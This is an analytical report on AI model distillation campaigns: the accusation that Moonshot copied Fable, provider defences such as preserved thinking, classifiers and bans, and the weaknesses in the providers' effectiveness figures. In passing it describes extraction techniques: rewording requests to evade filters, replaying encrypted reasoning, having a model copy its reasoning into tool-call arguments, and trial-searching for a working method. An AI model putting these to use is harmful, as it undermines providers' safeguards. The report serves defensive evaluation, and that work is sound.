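In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access methods. In September, the agencies called the Fable data that Moonshot had extracted "significant".

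Anthropic's September report gives little support to the accusation that Moonshot copied Fable. The report states that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and it describes attempts on Fable only in Zhipu's case. Anthropic says it published only a selection of cases, so it may have left out evidence against Moonshot, and the government may have other sources. But outsiders can't confirm the accusation from Anthropic's report.

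The accusation is consistent with the release dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A few weeks is too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but could be enough to collect examples and fine-tune a nearly finished model.

### Denials and silence

Moonshot's most detailed reply came from Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business. He was answering public speculation about K3, two months before Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying customers' requests. On 21 July he denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to original architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). He described a new training algorithm and changes to how the model handles long texts. Moonshot could have made all these changes and still fine-tuned K3 on Claude's answers, because a model's architecture doesn't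 determine where its training examples come from.

His argument got some support from Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball publicly attacked K3 but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance, 李 reports.

Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment before the outlet published its July article on the accusation. Its silence is weak evidence of anything, since companies also ignore journalists because of deadlines or legal advice.

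The Chinese government has replied more broadly. Its embassy in Washington called the July accusations "entirely unfounded", Business Today reports. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument might be relevant to whether distillation is acceptable, but not to whether it happened. A day after the agencies' advisory, the ministry said the new accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

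*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also objected to the lack of evidence for the July accusations, and that some praised K3's technical innovations. Their objection is fair, but the accusations could still be true. Providers have a reason to avoid publishing evidence, because a lab that learns which detail exposed it can remove that detail next time.

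### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can examine the finished model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that after K3's release, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis finding that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained Claude's outputs. The analysis doesn't show who collected them, because Moonshot could have bought transcripts or picked up Claude conversations from the public web.

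Kimi customers who saved replies from the summer could test the relay accusation by using the published weights of the same Kimi version to calculate how probable each reply is. If some replies are far too improbable, another model may have written them, and the customers could compare them with Claude's style. Moonshot may have run a slightly different version on its own servers, so the test would also need ordinary Kimi replies from the same period for comparison.

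The accounts themselves are out of reach. In the same September report, Anthropic printed domain names and a server address for the network of fake dating apps, which other investigators can look up. It printed nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. To check an attribution, an outsider would need at least:

- the dates and daily volume of each cluster, and samples of its prompts with personal details removed
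- the number of accounts and collecting requests that contain the identifying metadata
- evidence of who else used the same pool, and why Anthropic or OpenAI ruled them out
- the date of each partner's sighting, and what the partner already knew at the time

A provider could show these to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. The auditor could also test the investigators. Twenty companies could agree to send disguised traffic through resellers, and the investigators would have to name the company behind each cluster or say they can't tell. If they named 15 and got 14 right, readers would have a rough idea of how often a "high confidence" attribution is wrong. The test would probably overstate the investigators' accuracy, though, unless some of the companies planted a rival's name in their metadata.

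## What do providers do about detected campaigns, and how good is the evidence that it works?

A provider can act against a campaign without knowing which company is behind it. It can refuse requests, warn customers, close accounts or change what its models return. Providers have done some of this since 2023 but described little of it before 2026, and nearly all the results they report come from their own measurements.

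### From single suspensions to standing programmes

In the earliest well-known case, The Verge reported in December 2023, based on leaked internal documents, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had used OpenAI's models while developing its own. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account and described ByteDance's use of the API as minimal. ByteDance said it had a licence from Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models. The suspension followed the article, so it doesn't show that either OpenAI or Microsoft could have found the activity in its own logs.

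By September 2024, OpenAI was responding to single requests. It had just released o1, its first model with a hidden reasoning trace, and it warned users who asked o1 about its reasoning. Some users reported being warned for merely mentioning a "reasoning trace". One person who received a warning managed a programme that pays people to find security flaws in AI models. A rule this crude catches curious users as well as people collecting traces, who can avoid it by rewording their requests.

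In 2025, providers paid more attention to who their customers were. In April, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wants to verify 5,000 organisations within 90 days therefore needs documents from 5,000 people. In September, Anthropic extended its ban on customers from China and other unsupported regions to any company more than half owned by companies based there. Anthropic can enforce this rule only if it can find out who owns a company. A shell company like the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would probably pass a check that relied on the owner's own statement.

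### What each company discloses

The table summarises what the three providers that have published campaign figures say about their defences.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | On requests and replies | On single requests, and on patterns across traffic | No details |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Not mentioned by that name | In use, method not described | No details |
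| Human investigation | Yes, extent unknown | Yes, extent unknown | Yes, extent unknown |
| Bans | Thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week | Whole networks, after attribution where possible | No figures |
| Sign-up checks | Identity documents, tighter controls since July 2026 | Stricter checks on several account types, identity checks on suspicion | No details |
| Real-time action | Holds back output that might expose reasoning | Blocks requests | Recognised its disclosed campaign in real time |
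| Cloud hosts | Plans equal protection on partners' platforms | Some protections already cover three clouds | No details |

In February 2026, Anthropic tightened the checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most. It didn't say why, but such programmes often offer free credit or higher limits, which would help someone collecting model outputs.

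Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, gives the most detailed account of any single measure. The API now checks that each encrypted block representing Claude's earlier reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Customers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning. On some of the newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so an operator can't simply move saved conversations to new accounts after a ban.

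This check doesn't require Anthropic to know who is distilling, because it applies the same rule to honest customers and collectors. Anthropic first applied it to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Older accounts were exempt on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which gave collectors a reason to buy them. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic applied the check to all accounts, but older accounts remained exempt on Opus 5.5.

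OpenAI made similar changes. Tom's Hardware reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI closed a path that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents, and added checks that hold back streamed output if it might expose reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) adds that if a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also scan the arguments of tool calls (the instructions a model writes for an outside program), because a collector could otherwise have the model copy its reasoning into them.

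O'Shei, who writes about software on a personal site, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. A trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, so hiding it can let a harmful process run longer. The objection applies more to hidden reasoning in general than to these measures, since OpenAI's customers already received only summaries. But the new checks have their own drawbacks. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the tokens a customer pays for, and programs that shorten long conversations may need rewriting.

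Anthropic also limits how much persistent abusers can use, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude replies, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive. But at the invented price of three cents a request used earlier, the 12,000 test requests that one lab sent to find a working technique would have cost only $360. The charge would matter more to an operator who kept sending blocked requests at full volume. Honest customers also have to pay when the filters block their requests by mistake.

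Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have disclosed little about how they detect extraction. Microsoft's security team reportedly noticed the unusual traffic in autumn 2024, but the company has not published a comparable account of its methods. Its best-documented action against API abuse is a lawsuit it filed in December 2024 against people who had used stolen keys to make harmful images. What is known about Amazon's role comes mainly from its partner Anthropic, which applies preserved thinking to accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and treats accounts in the same Amazon or Google organisation as linked. This gives Anthropic some of the hosts' information about which accounts share an owner, but only for customers who declare their accounts as one organisation.

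### Ban at once, or keep watching?

Closing an account stops its collection immediately, but it also alerts the operator that the account was detected. The operator can then compare the closed accounts with those still open, change whatever the closed ones had in common and continue collecting. Some video game companies delay bans and remove cheaters in batches so that the makers of cheating software can't easily work out how the cheaters were detected.

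Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into the process, from generating data to launching a model. It also learned how quickly the accounts could switch to a new Claude model. That switch is some of the best evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, and Anthropic could not have observed it if it had removed every account at the first suspicion.

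However, Anthropic hasn't said when it detected the campaign, when it closed the accounts or how many of the 13 million exchanges took place in between. It may not have delayed the bans on purpose, since finding the rest of a network takes time. MiniMax also didn't give up. By September, Anthropic was describing a reseller that MiniMax had apparently built to harvest other people's exchanges. Watching the campaign may have helped Anthropic recognise later ones, but the company hasn't given an example.

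A simple calculation shows when waiting pays off. Suppose an operator collects $v$ exchanges a day through two pools of accounts, and the provider has found only one of them. If the provider bans that pool immediately, the operator moves all the traffic to the other, which the provider needs $s$ days to find. If the provider watches for $w$ days first, it has a probability $p$ of discovering the second pool and closing both together. If it fails, it bans the first pool and still needs $s$ days to find the other. The expected losses are

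$$\text{ban now: } vs \qquad \text{watch first: } vw + (1-p)\,vs$$

The provider loses less data by watching than by acting immediately when $p > w/s$, where $p$ is the chance that watching reveals the second pool, $w$ is the number of days spent watching, and $s$ is the number of days the provider would otherwise need to find that pool. If the provider watches for five days and would otherwise need 20, the chance of success has to exceed 25%. At 200,000 exchanges a day, a failed watch loses an extra million exchanges, while a successful one reduces the loss by three million.

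The provider can improve these odds by giving the known pool less useful replies while it watches. If the known pool carries half the traffic and its replies lose 90% of their training value, the threshold falls from 25% to about 14%. But a reseller's pool also serves people who only want help with their work, who would also get the worse replies. Secret changes would also conflict with Anthropic's statement at the release of Fable 5 that its interventions against distillation attempts would be visible to the user (quoted in Willison, 2026).

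Watching a campaign instead of stopping it can also hurt people outside the provider's business. While the campaign continues, the owners of stolen cards and API keys lose more money each day, and a relay keeps sending its users' private data to a company they didn't choose.

Anthropic's policy is to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before banning them, which takes time. Yet according to KultureGeek, the company reported in October that it had banned some accounts less than two hours after an operation began. Anthropic can do both if the fast bans fall on networks it has already studied. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would deliver only about 70 replies in two hours. If the account cost the operator $2, that would add almost three cents to the price of each reply.

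OpenAI's July case is harder to interpret. OpenAI dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July, and it fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July, three days after the second day of heavy traffic. It may have noticed the first requests and chosen to wait, or it may have found them in its logs only after the heavy traffic, which would mean detection took about three weeks.

### When the collector can go elsewhere

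Strong defences at one provider can push collectors towards its competitors or its own older models. Zhipu, for example, gave up on Fable and turned to another company's models, which Anthropic says Zhipu judged to be less well protected.

Suppose a useful reply costs a collector 5 cents at one provider, 8 cents at a second and 20 cents at a third. If the third provider's defences raise its cost to $2, nothing changes for the collector. If the first provider raises its cost to 50 cents, the collector moves to the second and pays 3 cents more per reply. This assumes all three give equally good replies. A collector who needs the best model's help with one difficult skill can't switch so easily.

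Sharing indicators, the technical traces that identify a campaign, can make collection harder at every participating provider at once. The most useful indicators are the ones an operator can't replace quickly. A list of residential proxy addresses may be out of date within minutes, but a batch of virtual cards, a prompt template or a relay server's configuration can stay in use for weeks. A provider can share a template as MinHash signatures instead of sharing customers' text.

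Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a payment card issuer or a gateway as part of a campaign, honest customers may lose access to several models on the same day and be left without an alternative. Recipients should therefore investigate shared indicators rather than ban customers based on them alone.

#### The Forum and the government

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI passed its findings from July to the Frontier Model Forum and to government information-sharing channels. The Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum published a classification of distillation methods, which at least gives companies common names for the methods they detect. Anthropic says it shares indicators with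 other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

The government can contribute things that no provider has, such as intelligence about a lab's internal systems, and it can warn companies outside the Forum. NSA, CISA and FBI did so publicly in a joint advisory in September. Campaign operators can also read a published warning, so specific indicators have to be shared through closed channels. Neither the Forum nor the agencies report how many warnings they pass on, how long the warnings take to arrive or how many campaigns recipients stopped because of them.

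The best public evidence that a warning can protect several providers at once comes from outside researchers who got weaker models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out stronger models' encrypted reasoning. The attack no longer worked after the three companies acknowledged their report. A company can fix a software flaw like this once and test the fix. Information about a pool of accounts goes out of date much faster, and recipients can't easily tell whether acting on it stopped anyone.

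Collectors can also get around a provider's defences by using its models through a cloud host. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step is to extend the protection on its own platform to models on partners' platforms. Until then, collectors have a reason to prefer the partners. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also considers cooperation from cloud platforms essential. A host might lose paying customers by cooperating, and Anthropic says it has already lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic through its own measures. These figures suggest that Anthropic acted on a large scale, but they don't show how much of the traffic was distillation, because closing a reseller's account cuts off all of its customers, whether or not they were distilling.

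### What the results measure

#### OpenAI's weekly bans

OpenAI takes action every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to distillation campaigns, according to OKDiario. This figure doesn't measure whether enforcement works. OpenAI gives no earlier figure for comparison, and doesn't say how many accounts it missed or how much each account collected before OpenAI acted.

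Unless a provider also reports how many requests the banned accounts sent before they were closed, a higher number of bans can accompany a smaller loss. If a provider closes 10,000 accounts after four requests each, the collectors have sent 40,000 requests. Zhipu's 273 accounts sent about three million exchanges to Anthropic in ten days. A provider that closed 273 such accounts at the end of the ten days would report far fewer bans but would have lost about 75 times as many exchanges.

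The trend in the weekly number is just as ambiguous. A rise could mean that OpenAI is finding more of the campaigns or that operators are replacing their accounts more often, and a fall could mean that operators have given up or learned to hide. The figure does show that OpenAI's detection is ongoing, and that operators could still obtain many new accounts more than a year after OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations.

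#### Anthropic's fall of 90% to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states that "early evidence" suggests distillers are harvesting around 90% to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times, this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is 10 to 100 times lower than before. That range is wide enough that if distillers used to extract a billion reasoning tokens a week, they might now be getting 100 million or 10 million.

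The measure leaves out much of what collectors want, because final answers, grades and newly written tasks aren't reasoning tokens. A relay that passes on its users' requests and keeps only the answers could continue at full volume without affecting the result. A short summary of Anthropic's post claims a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", which is broader than what the company measured.

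Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose collectors extract 100 million tokens a week, and the provider detects 80 million of them. After it improves its defences, it detects only 4 million, a fall of 95%. If the undetected 20 million continue, the real fall is 76%. If some collectors switch to methods the provider doesn't recognise and the undetected amount grows to 40 million, the real fall is only 56%.

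The published accounts don't give the dates of the comparison. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers in June, when it released Fable 5, but preserved thinking began only on 31 August, six weeks before the announcement. Campaigns come in bursts that can last less than three weeks, so a lull in September could explain part of the drop. KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited the result, and that Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet seen a highly sophisticated, persistent attack on the new defences.

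It is also unclear how much campaign detection contributed. Anthropic introduced controls on moving reasoning between accounts and models, a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and faster action against networks of accounts. If the controls stopped 80% of extraction, the classifier stopped 75% of what remained, and bans on account networks stopped half of the rest, extraction would fall by 97.5%. Without any bans, it would still fall by 95%. Both figures are within Anthropic's range, so the range can't show whether finding coordinated accounts made a large difference or almost none.

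Anthropic could separate some of these effects with data it already has. On Fable 5.1, accounts opened just before 31 August are exempt from preserved thinking, while those opened just after are not, and both face the same classifier. If suspicious accounts in the older group yield much more reasoning than those in the newer group, preserved thinking probably explains the difference. Collectors may have chosen older accounts deliberately, though, so Anthropic would also need to compare the number of suspicious accounts in each group. It hasn't published such a comparison.

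#### Did Fable 5 keep collectors out?

The Next Web (2026) reports that shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution predicted that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own work. Anthropic's September report partly supports his prediction, since the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. But Zhipu was frustrated by safeguards against hacking requests, so the case is weak evidence about Fable's defences against distillation. US agencies also claim that Moonshot obtained a significant amount of data from Fable.

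Even if Fable was well protected, collectors could still use Opus. The roughly 190 million exchanges in the September report went mostly to Opus models, and the labs evidently found them valuable. Defending the newest model preserves its lead over competitors for a time, but it reduces the total loss only if older models are also protected or no longer worth copying. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's two-stage classifier runs on Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. That list omits Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, the models Alibaba and Zhipu used.

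#### OpenAI's fall from 54.0% to 0.2%

In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDiario reports that their success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI used six attacking models that could adapt to the system's responses. The comparison has a clearer baseline than Anthropic's, but it measures how well a model resists extraction and doesn't test whether a provider can detect a campaign among millions of honest customers.

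The improvement is still large. The 16,000 requests OpenAI saw in July would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at the old average success rate, compared with 32 at the new rate. The July operators' actual success rate is unknown.

An average can also hide a method that works reliably. If all the remaining successes came from one technique in 500 that always worked, a collector could find it by trial and then use only that. Anthropic saw a lab do roughly this with 12,000 test requests. The search makes the collector easier to detect, because someone who needs hundreds of failed attempts to find a working method sends many more suspicious requests than someone who succeeds every second time. The low success rate protects the reasoning if the provider closes the accounts during the search. Otherwise, the collector may soon have a method that succeeds far more than 0.2% of the time.

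It is also unclear how much a collector loses without the reasoning. Asianet Newsable reported that in OpenAI's experiment, a student model trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead of one trained only on summaries after further reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less computing. A fall in extracted reasoning may therefore overstate the fall in what a student can learn.

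### Numbers the providers haven't published

To judge a programme, a customer or regulator would need to know how often it makes mistakes, how quickly it acts, how much it lets through and whether the campaign operators come back.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | None found | Below 0.1% for blocking reasoning extraction, none for finding campaigns | None found |
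| Time to detection | Unknown, with up to four weeks from first activity to disruption in July | Some bans within two hours, no typical time | "Real time", no figure |
| Data lost before the ban | Requests counted for one campaign, successes unknown | Exchanges counted for most campaigns, usable share unknown | Prompts counted for one campaign, usable share unknown |
| Return after the ban | None found | Examples, but no rate | None found |
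| Outside audit | None found | None found | None found |

Time to detection has to be measured across all campaigns, because the fastest cases are a poor guide to the rest. At Alibaba's peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, two hours would allow about 250,000 exchanges, more than the entire count for DeepSeek in February. If a provider caught nine campaigns running at that rate within two hours and a tenth after 30 days, its median would be at most two hours, but the tenth would account for almost all of the lost data. Providers should publish the total volume lost as well as the median time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the collector obtains, so volume is a better measure of the harm than the number of accounts.

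The return rate is the share of banned operators who start collecting again within, say, 30 days. A provider can count only the returns it recognises. If it finds half of the returning operators and reports that 30% came back, the true rate is about 60%. A provider that is bad at linking new accounts to banned operators would therefore report a low return rate and appear more successful than it is. Operators who move to a competitor would also count as gone unless the two companies compared their records.

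An outside audit could measure some of this directly. With the provider's consent, auditors could open accounts through resellers and run 30 small campaigns whose timing and prompts the provider's investigators didn't know. They would record when each ended and how many useful replies it had gathered by then. If the provider stopped 24 of the 30, its detection rate for campaigns of that kind would probably lie between about 60% and 90%. The auditors could also run 30 legitimate but unusual workloads, such as private benchmarks and large grading jobs, to see how many the provider stopped. Thirty legitimate workloads would be far too few to confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%, but enough to find out if a detector regularly flags large grading jobs as distillation.
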